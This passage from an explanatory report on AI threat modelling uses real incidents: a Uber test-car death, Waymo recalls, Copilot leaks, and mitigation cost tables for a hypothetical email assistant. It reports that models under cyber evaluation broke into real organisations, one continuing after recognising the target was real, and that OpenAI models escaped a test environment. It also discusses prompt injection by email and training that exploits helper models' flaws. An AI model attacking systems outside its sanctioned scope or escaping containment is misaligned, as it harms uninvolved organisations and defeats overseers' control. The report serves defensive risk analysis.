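The voice-recognition case began in 2014, when the BBC found that some international students were paying others to sit English tests for them. The testing company, ETS, used software to look for voices that suggested a stand-in had taken the test. ETS classed 58% of 58,459 UK tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, leaving 3% unflagged. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, started cancelling visas without first getting an expert opinion on the evidence. Later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Of 12,500 people who appealed against their immigration decisions, 3,600 won, though only some did so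 by disproving the accusation.

A threat model for that system would have needed to include "a student who did not cheat loses their visa" among the harms that come from the system. A team that listed only ways to cheat would have left it out.

The disability case is from Idaho, where the state tried to use a formula to set limits on people's assistance. Its developers had to discard two-thirds of the historical records because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense, and built the formula from the rest. People whose support suddenly fell could appeal, but the officials hearing the appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result. The corresponding entry is "a person loses support because of bad records, and nobody who hears the appeal can overrule the formula". Raji and colleagues use the case twice, as an implementation failure and as an example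 of a missing safety feature.

A task is impossible if the data does not contain enough information to determine what the buyer wants to know. A better model or a more careful reviewer will not help, and the buyer's only sound choice is not to use the product for that task. A team can address this at the start of a threat model by recording the assumption that the task is possible and the evidence for it.

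The classification doesn't show how common each type is. Raji and colleagues give no counts, and their cases are ones that journalists noticed. They also set aside failures in the infrastructure and environment around the product, which excludes many problems with permissions and configuration. A team that used the ten types as a checklist would therefore still need its diagram of the whole system.

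### The Uber test-car death

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes without assigning blame, obtained the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

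| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
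| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, at a distance of about 350 feet, but the software failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's movement from the object's earlier positions and the usual goal of that type of object, so it expected a bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never had the history that would have shown her walking steadily across the road.

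The designers also hadn't included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. The software could predict such a crossing only from the measured speed of someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

Uber deliberately designed the car to behave as it did in the last 1.2 seconds. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning during that second. Afterwards, the car would brake if braking within the limit could still prevent the crash. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. Uber told investigators that it wanted to avoid sudden, dangerous manoeuvres in response to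 false alarms.

The Volvo came with collision warning and emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research organisation's test with a crash dummy also found that the standard car would stop in time or slow down significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority, and left Volvo's system on.

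With that protection off and the software's braking held back, the operator was the main safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react in time to prevent the crash.

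The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing had contributed. Raji and colleagues list the crash under missing safety features and describe the missing safeguards as its probable cause, which goes a little further than the NTSB's finding.

Uber had good reason to doubt that operators would always watch the road. People are poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse as failures become rarer. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. The cars had driver-facing cameras, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. In autumn 2017 Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, partly to run more cars. The division had no dedicated safety manager.

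Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators said they met them routinely. A threat model could have listed the harm as "the car hits a pedestrian who is crossing away from a crosswalk". Listing the assumption "the operator will see the pedestrian and brake" beside it would have been more revealing, and Uber could have tested that assumption by watching a sample of its recordings. The email firm made a similar assumption when it supposed that employees would notice an odd message in their "Sent" folder.

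When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention in real time and limited speeds to 25 mph. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer held back emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation, a revised version of the software would have prevented the crash.

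### School buses in Austin

Human checks can also fail when the machine has behaved correctly. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. According to a letter from the Austin school district, described by The Robot Report, Waymo's driverless taxis had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the start of the 2025–26 school year. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem.

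The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025. In December Waymo issued a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo said updates it had completed by 17 November had "meaningfully improved" the cars' behaviour around school buses.

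On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a bus that was picking up children, and stopped. It sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), doesn't yet explain why the assistant got it wrong.

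Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and the Waymo was the first to stop. This incident is compatible with Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. To test the claim, investigators would need to know how many stopped buses each group encounters and how many it passes.

A team that treated remote assistance only as a safeguard would have missed this failure. Its threat model needed to include the line "a remote assistant wrongly tells a stopped car that it may go", with a well-meaning employee as the actor. The team would then have had to ask whether one mistaken answer should be enough to move the car.

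The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA was examining whether the 2025 update had failed, because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said it was in place.

### Hazards that a car recognises and still mishandles

Other Waymo recalls in 2026 involved unusual road conditions. Failure to recognise what was in front of the car explains only some of these incidents. In a recall of 3,791 cars over flooded roads, the fault was that a car on a faster road could detect standing water and slow down without stopping, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports.

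Another recall came after some cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes two possible causes from the recall notice: the car might fail to recognise the zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Better recognition would help only with the first cause.

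The problem came back in the autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of Waymo's NHTSA filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports eight cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then restricted where the cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 cases. California banned its cars from freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving in the rest of the country.

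The same filing describes a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car correctly stopped at the officer's signal. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and once they had passed, the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. Its software hadn't reliably retained the instruction while the officer was out of sight. Uber's software had failed in a similar way eight years earlier, when it discarded a pedestrian's previous positions.

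A threat model for a self-driving car needs to include cases where the car fails to recognise a hazard, recognises it but responds wrongly, or loses track of it after recognising it. A test of whether the software labels pictures correctly would miss the last two. Finding them requires tests of the complete car, as does checking how it handles missing stop signs, which designers have to expect anyway.

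### Agents with more access than the task needs

An agent can damage or expose data by making a mistake with something it is allowed to use. In 2025, Copilot exposed cached copies of private code repositories. These contained working passwords or keys, so one unsuitable answer could have given a user access to other systems too. A threat model would list this under STRIDE's information disclosure category as "the assistant shows a user stored material that the user has no right to see". A team would find it by asking who can read each data store, including caches, through the assistant.

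Suppose the invented email firm gives its assistant a tool for deleting messages, and an employee asks it to clear out old newsletters. The assistant searches for "newsletter" and deletes every result, including the thread in which a client approved a newsletter's text. The model has misunderstood an ordinary request and destroyed a record, and the employee may not notice for months.

How far the damage spreads depends on the surrounding system. If the firm's code limits the tool to one mailbox and deleted mail stays recoverable for 90 days, the employee loses only some time. But the service credential opens all 500 mailboxes, so a mistake in the code that applies the limit could let the tool delete mail across the whole firm while tidying one employee's mailbox.

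The firm already counts an unrecoverable deletion as unacceptable, and adding a tool is one of the events after which it reviews its threat model. The entry to add is "the assistant deletes the wrong messages on a legitimate request", with how many mailboxes this could affect and how soon someone would have to notice. Approval steps and narrower permissions could each limit the loss.

### Evaluations connected to the real internet

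In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Nobody had meant to attack those organisations. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network, and their instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments.

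Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic found six runs in which a model had reached real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of the disclosure had not noticed anything.

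OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out, whereas Anthropic's used a connection that was already open. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began, and monitoring the logs while they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also thinks clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

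Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The evidence supports that description for the start of each run, when the models had been told that nothing they met was real, but it is weaker for what came later. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the open internet, then reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation. Only the third model, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real, and Anthropic says that this model should also have stopped earlier. Anthropic is also reporting on its own products, although METR, an independent evaluation organisation, was in talks to review the transcripts.

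Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody needs to fear an AI system working too well until it works at all. Anthropic's models were competent at the task, and the harm came from assigning it to them in the wrong setting. Reviewers who checked only whether the product worked would have approved them.

The most important line in the threat model was the assumption that "machines in the test environment cannot reach the internet". The threat model should have listed a harm beside it: "a model under test attacks an organisation that has nothing to do with the test". A team could easily leave out that harm if it listed only assets inside the environment, since everything there was fictional. Someone could easily have checked the assumption before each series of tests by trying to contact an outside address from every machine the model would use.

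## Why do basic failures dominate, and will that last?

Anthropic's models reached real companies through a connection that someone had left open, and phishers caused errors in a commercial detector by blurring logos. There are four plausible reasons why failures like these outnumber clever attacks on models. Attackers take the easiest route that works, ordinary faults are common and need no expertise, errors can occur every time a system is used while skilled attackers are rare, and other parts of the system are often easier to reach than the model. Each reason depends on conditions that can change.

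### The cheapest route

Security measures rarely make an attack impossible. Apruzzese and colleagues describe their purpose as raising the attacker's costs, either by making the attack take more resources or by making failure more painful, for instance through a higher risk of getting caught. Most attackers will then go ahead only if they expect to gain more than they spend. The resulting grid is simple:

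| | Low cost to the attacker | High cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **High benefit to the attacker** | Very likely | Likely |
| **Low benefit to the attacker** | Likely | Unlikely |

In the email firm's attack tree, stealing a contract with a hostile email costs £40, which puts the attack in the top left of the grid. The optimised attack steals the same contract for £5,010 and belongs in the top right, which is labelled "likely". But a thief who can choose between the two has no reason to pay more, so a team has to compare each attack with the alternatives before it uses the grid.

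In the 2021 phishing contest, every query counted against the contestants, and the winners turned to slow, expert work. This is some evidence that people choose methods based on the effort and penalties involved.

Readers of a research paper can easily misjudge how much effort an attack takes. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos argued that calculating an adversarial example is easy compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common feature for defenders to spot. He bet that if someone used most published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours and the attacker would have to rewrite the tool. Nobody has tested this claim, which a company is making about its own product. Battista Biggio, a well-known researcher in the field, replied that it would depend, and that his own work had never aimed to get past a complete antivirus product, only to show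 that some ideas for detectors were much less secure. Apruzzese and colleagues think both men have a point, because Berlin was talking about criminals who attack at scale, while researchers usually imagine subtle attackers.

### Common faults, constant use and models that are hard to reach

Most published flaws in language-model software are traditional ones, and an attacker can often look up how to exploit them. Some flaws specific to machine learning also take no expertise to exploit. For example, anyone can mislead CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, by putting misleading words in the picture, and good ordinary security would not prevent this.

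The number of errors grows with use, while the number of attacks depends on how many attackers there are and what they could gain. If the email firm doubled its staff, its assistant would make about 250 errors a year instead of 125, but there would not be twice as many thieves capable of an optimised attack. This reasoning works for a system with many users and little worth stealing, but it is much less reassuring for one that approves a few very large payments.

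The last reason, that the model is hard to reach, holds only for some systems. A spammer has to get past three other layers before reaching Facebook's content detectors, and fewer than one in 20 respondents to the survey by Grosse and others gave outsiders access to the model itself. But at the email firm, any stranger can send text to the model, while the service credential is behind a login. As more companies connect models to mailboxes and the web, the model will often become the easiest part to reach. That alone won't make basic failures less common, because an attacker can mislead the model in plain English.

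### Are basic failures more frequent?

People who say that basic failures dominate may mean that these failures are more frequent, cause more total harm, or are easier to prevent. These claims need different evidence, and a company can accept one without accepting the others.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that basic failures are more common than specialised attacks. The phishing screenshots, the published software flaws, Microsoft's tests and the incidents without an attacker all support it, although none of them comes from a representative sample of deployed systems. Forecasts of a surge in specialised attacks have little support. In 2020 the research company Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues found only a handful of such attacks in the AI Incident Database,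 but the database doesn't cover cyberattacks in general, so this is only a rough check on the forecast.

Skilled attacks may be missing from the records because they succeeded without being noticed. A spy who copies one file may leave no sign, unlike a spammer who posts thousands of times. The organisations that Anthropic contacted about intrusions by its models had not noticed them. Some victims notice an attack but say little about it. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, refers to "numerous" incidents in which attackers used AI tools. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

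Incident databases that rely on news coverage also miss ordinary errors. Few journalists would report that an AI assistant had attached the wrong contract, and the firm might never tell the client. An ingenious attack makes a better news story or conference talk.

The records therefore undercount both kinds of failure, and nobody knows by how much. Skilled attacks are still unlikely to outnumber ordinary errors, because one busy office could produce a hundred errors in a year. It is less certain that crude attacks outnumber skilled ones, because skilled attackers have more ways to stay hidden.

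### Do they cause more harm?

Frequency says little about total harm. Suppose a large company has 1,000 basic failures a year at £2,000 each, and a 10% chance each year of a skilled attack that costs £50 million:

basic failures: 1,000 × £2,000 = £2 million a year

skilled attack: 0.1 × £50 million = £5 million a year

The skilled attack accounts for most of the expected loss, yet the company has about a 35% chance of going ten years without one (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Its incident log could then contain 10,000 basic failures and no skilled attacks. These figures are invented, and if the skilled attack cost sufficiently less, basic failures would account for most of the expected loss.

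The attacker grid can't settle the matter because it uses the attacker's benefit, not the victim's loss. In an example from Apruzzese and colleagues, a ransomware victim refuses to pay, so the attacker earns nothing, but the victim still has to rebuild its systems. A hostile government may also accept high costs for a result that would earn a criminal nothing. Apruzzese and colleagues note that even governments have limited resources, but agree that companies would have reason to prepare for a state-backed attack that could disable an entire system.

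Conventional failures can also be enormous. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes an FBI alert about a compromise that affected customers of an online backup service. The attackers then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. None of the studies described so far adds up losses by type of failure, so the claim about total harm remains unproven. A team can still estimate the worst outcome of each route into its own system, as the email firm did when it noted that the service credential opens 500 mailboxes.

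### Are they easier to prevent?

A single conventional fault is often easy to fix. Operators can replace a leaked password or install an update, and developers know how to prevent SQL injection. Fixing such faults everywhere and keeping them fixed is much harder. Nearly half of the internet-facing language-model services that researchers could check were running versions with known, exploitable flaws. Other basic failures, including plain-English prompt injection and lapses of attention by human reviewers, have no complete fix.

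Attacks that exploit what a model has learned are usually harder to prevent, partly because the defences weaken the system in other ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of antivirus software that learns continuously as malware changes. Its developers can harden it against deceptive files, but that makes it worse at detecting new malware. Persistent attackers can exploit whichever compromise the developers choose.

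*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports results for DiffPure, then a leading defence against adversarial attacks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the defended model correctly labelled 74% of unaltered pictures but only 43% after small adversarial changes. On a collection of celebrity faces, the defence reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 99.43% to 94%. FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

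Individual faults with known remedies are therefore easier to prevent, but basic failures as a group are not. A team has to ask how it would fix each failure in its threat model, whatever kind it is.

Operators may still need to address the harder attacks even when outsiders can't see the model. Apruzzese and colleagues' anonymous reviewers argued that a defence may reasonably assume that attackers can only send queries, but it should not work only because attackers don't know what the defender is doing. A query limit, unlike a secret list of forbidden phrases, meets this standard because it still works after the operator publishes it. Song and Mittal, whom Apruzzese and colleagues cite, found that knowing a model's internals gave attackers much less of an advantage than earlier estimates had suggested.

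### How fast is the cost of skill falling?

Skilled attacks are rare partly because skilled people are expensive. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been measuring how much of a skilled attacker's work AI models can do.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) covers tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then worked out how long a task could be, in expert time, before a model's success rate fell below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the limit was 16 minutes.

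In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. In February 2026 AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would increase the length almost sixfold in a year. Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted.

AISI can't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by the research firm Lyptus put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. The two groups disagree on the exact doubling time but agree that it is a matter of months.

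### Breaking into a hardened network

AISI also tests models on "ranges", which are simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports results from its hardest range so far. Zero Energy had stronger defences than earlier ranges, which were weakly defended, and unlike them it had no route planted by the designers. The models had to obtain a stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the part of the network that held research data.

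GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The models ran experiments to work out how unfamiliar services behaved, and built tools when they needed them.

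A real attacker would face obstacles that the $168 doesn't account for. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. Nobody was watching the network, and one of Windows' main password protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. The figure therefore covers only the computing needed to take over a network from a good starting position, and excludes the cost of getting in and the risk of getting caught.

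AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. But the test gave the models a favourable starting position, so it doesn't establish the minimum an outsider could do to a defended company.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), takes a similar view. He warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks without human help. He points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that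 the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Safeguards on commercial models offer less protection once anyone can download a model of similar ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading downloadable models performed about as well as the best commercial models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025. Haigh expects downloadable models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

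The downloadable models are also cheaper. On the shorter tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, a difference of about 45 times. The gap was larger for one long run on an AISI range, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, but that comparison is misleading because V4-Pro didn't get nearly as far.

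### What cheaper attacks change

When attacks become cheaper, they move from the right-hand column of the attacker grid to the left. The change is greatest in the bottom row, where "unlikely" becomes "likely". Stealing files that would sell for $500 from a small company was never worth a week of an expert's time, but it could be worth $168 of computing.

Criminals have already begun to use this kind of automation. ARTEX, a free tool released in the summer of 2026, turns a goal written in plain language into commands for AI agents to carry out. It relies on commercial and downloadable models. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that people with minimal expertise can use it to attack many targets at once. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. According to NDTV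 Profit, attackers used ARTEX against financial institutions in South Korea and stole about 67,000 people's data. The developer has withdrawn the tool, but copies still circulate.

So far, AI has mainly made it easier to attack the ordinary software that surrounds a model. CISA finds that attackers' AI tools change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques used or the flaws targeted. The FBI considers ARTEX particularly effective against neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services that nobody has switched off. The Astra models' attacks were more original, but they too targeted Windows servers and passwords.

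AI could also make attacks on the model itself cheaper. If an agent costing £150 replaced the £4,000 specialist in the email firm's attack tree, the optimised attack would cost £1,160 instead of £5,010. The hostile email would still cost £40 and the stolen credential £350, or less if AI made phishing cheaper too. A thief would therefore have a reason to use the optimised attack only after the firm had closed the other routes. At £1,160, a thief might realistically do so, and the firm could no longer rank the threat last because of its cost.

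Defenders can use the same models. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities, and a system's owner has the advantage of access to its code and settings. But someone still has to write, test and install each repair, sometimes taking a service offline, and a forgotten supplier portal may have no one responsible for this. Haigh wants organisations to fix flaws within hours, not days, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Automation is therefore likely to help organisations that maintain their systems and hurt those that don't.

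Haigh also advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The email firm's threat model lists the events that trigger a review. Haigh's advice suggests adding another event, when a widely available model carries out an attack that the team had ranked low because of its cost.

### When models train and check one another

Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone chooses the inputs to mislead it. Robustness matters little to the email firm while thieves have easier options. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that it will matter much more as developers rely on models to train and supervise other models.

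The essay distinguishes a main system, which acts in the world, from helpers that train or check it. In a common training method, a helper learns from people's ratings to score answers, and the developer then repeatedly adjusts the main system to earn higher scores. If the helper wrongly gives high scores to confident nonsense, the adjustments will make the main system produce more of it, even if nobody intends this. Training can find the helper's mistakes even when the search is crude, because it makes a very large number of attempts.

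Two of the reasons specialised attacks are rare don't apply here. Training continually searches for the helper's weaknesses, so no skilled attacker is needed. The search also reaches the helper directly, because training is designed to raise the helper's score.

The essay rates the risk of exploitation as high for this method and for several proposals in which models help people judge work too difficult to check alone. It rates the risk as low to medium for tools that only inspect a system, because the system isn't trained on their results. Some pressure towards exploitation remains if developers keep changing the system until the tool stops reporting problems. These ratings are the authors' judgements.

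Their best evidence that capable models remain exploitable comes from the board game Go. Wang and others trained a program to exploit KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The same strategy worked against two other Go programs. The researchers had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, because they are designed mainly to withstand an opponent. But this is only one game, and it doesn't show how often a helper would fail in practice.

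In 2023 the authors, whose organisation works on the problem, guessed that there was a 20% chance researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance they never would. By "solve" they meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. The weakest step in their argument is from an exploited helper to serious harm, because that also depends on whether people notice the errors and on what the main system has permission to do. They were more hopeful about training methods that tolerate unreliable helpers than about making every model robust.

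A smaller version of the problem could arise at the email firm if it used a second model to approve the assistant's outgoing messages. A thief would have to mislead both models, which is harder if they make different mistakes. If the models came from the same supplier, one email might mislead both, and a test on ordinary mail would not reveal this weakness. If the firm later used the second model's approvals to train the assistant, the training would reward any message the second model approved, including those it should have stopped.

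## How do you choose mitigations from a threat model?

The email firm has found more threats than it can afford to deal with, so its team has to work out which measures would save more than they cost. Apruzzese and colleagues offer a quick method that carries on from their attacker grid. The attacker's costs and benefits give the likelihood of an attack. The team then simulates the attack to see how much damage it would do, and combines the two into a level of risk:

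| | Low damage | High damage |
|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | Mild risk | High risk |
| **Low likelihood** | Low risk | Mild risk |

A second grid sets that risk against the cost of a countermeasure, including its development, upkeep and any loss of performance:

| | Low cost of defence | High cost of defence |
|---|---|---|
| **High risk** | Yes | Maybe |
| **Low risk** | Maybe | No |

On this view, a company may sensibly choose not to defend against a very damaging attack if hardly anyone is likely to try it. Apruzzese and colleagues also want cost estimates to include people's time. Of the papers they reviewed, 57% tried to measure the cost of an attack or defence, but these often left out human effort. They suggest roughly estimating how long the code took to write, for instance from the project's revision history.

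The grids help a team sort a long list quickly. But the first has three levels of risk and the second only two, so the team has to decide for itself how to treat a mild risk. "Mild" also covers very different problems, including a disaster that happens once in 20 years and a small mistake that happens every month.

### The email assistant in numbers

Expected loss allows finer comparisons. Suppose the firm's team settles on these figures, which are invented:

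| Threat | Occasions per year | Chance of harm each time | Cost of the harm | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked service credential | 0.05 (one leak in 20 years) | 100% | £4,000,000 | £200,000 |
| Hostile email | 200 attempts | 1% | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Wrong attachment | 100,000 files sent outside | 0.01% | £6,000 | £60,000 |
| Optimised attack | 0.1 (one attempt in ten years) | 50% | £50,000 | £2,500 |

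An optimised attack is 50 times as likely to work as a single hostile email, but hostile emails arrive about four times a week.

The team considers four measures. It could replace the service credential with a separate one for each user, add a filter that looks for instructions in incoming mail, or make an employee approve every message the assistant sends outside the firm. The fourth is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples together with the correct answers. The firm would have to pay its supplier for a model trained this way. The annual savings and costs below are also invented.

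| Measure | What it prevents | Saving | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-user credentials | 90% of the credential loss | £180,000 | £40,000 | £140,000 |
| Filter | 80% of the hostile-email loss | £80,000 | £20,000 | £60,000 |
| Approval | 95% of the hostile-email and optimised-attack losses, 80% of the wrong-attachment loss | £145,375 | £100,000 | £45,375 |
| Adversarial training | 50% of the optimised-attack loss | £1,250 | £100,000 | −£98,750 |

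Each of three measures would pay for itself on its own, but the firm should buy only two of them, per-user credentials and either the filter or approval. If the firm already has the filter, approval would save only another £69,375, because few hostile emails would be left to stop, and would cost £100,000. If it already has approval, the filter would save another £4,000 and cost £20,000. Per-user credentials deal with a different loss, so they are worth having either way.

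The filter is a better choice than approval only while it stops more than about 65% of hostile emails (0.65 × £100,000 − £20,000 = £45,000), and it may fall below that rate once attackers adapt.

The filter's price also leaves out false alarms. Gilmer and colleagues note that mistaking an important email for spam is worse than letting spam through, and that designers of spam filters already allow for this. Suppose outsiders send the firm a million emails a year, and each one that the filter wrongly blocks costs the firm £100. Then 600 false alarms, or 0.06% of the mail, would wipe out the filter's £60,000 net gain.

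Adversarial training is far from worth its cost. Skilled attackers try once a decade, and it would break even only if they tried about eight times a year.

### When does a more robust model pay?

For a classifier, a team can calculate how common attacks must be before a robust model is worth using. Such a model usually gets more attacked inputs right and fewer ordinary ones. Let s be the share of inputs that come from attackers, a the percentage points of accuracy lost on ordinary inputs, and g the percentage points gained on attacked inputs. If every error costs the same, the robust model does better when

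s × g > (1 − s) × a

and the two models break even at

s = a ÷ (a + g)

Gilmer and colleagues give an example in which the break-even share is 7.1%, below which the undefended model makes fewer errors. That figure depends on attackers using the method the researchers tested.

The example comes from work by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to each possible label. In this defence, developers train the model to give similar scores to a picture and to an adversarial version of it. On ImageNet, the defended model was right about 27.9% of attacked pictures, compared with 0.7% for a model with ordinary training. That is a gain of 27.2 points. Kannan and colleagues reported a "slight dip" in accuracy on ordinary pictures, to 72%. Working backwards from the 7.1%, the dip must have been about 2.08 points:

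2.08 ÷ (2.08 + 27.2) ≈ 0.071

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) soon cast doubt on the 27.9% figure. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, they tested a model that Kannan and his co-authors had released. The attack searches for a damaging change in small steps, and the original tests had used at most ten. Engstrom and colleagues allowed up to 1,000, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. An undefended model also scored roughly zero. Even if it scored exactly zero, the defence would have gained only 0.6 points, and the break-even share of inputs supplied by attackers would rise from 7.1% to about 78%.

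The defence's designers accepted this result for the released model, but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, then tested a second released model. With more steps and 100 random restarts, they cut its accuracy under attack from 31.8% to 3.6%. Some versions of the defence kept a little robustness, but in one test, adding logit pairing to adversarial training gained 0.2 points on attacked pictures and lost 4.2 on ordinary ones, a break-even share of 95%.

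Their accuracy figures also allow the same calculation for adversarial training by itself. In these cases, half of the training pictures were adversarial:

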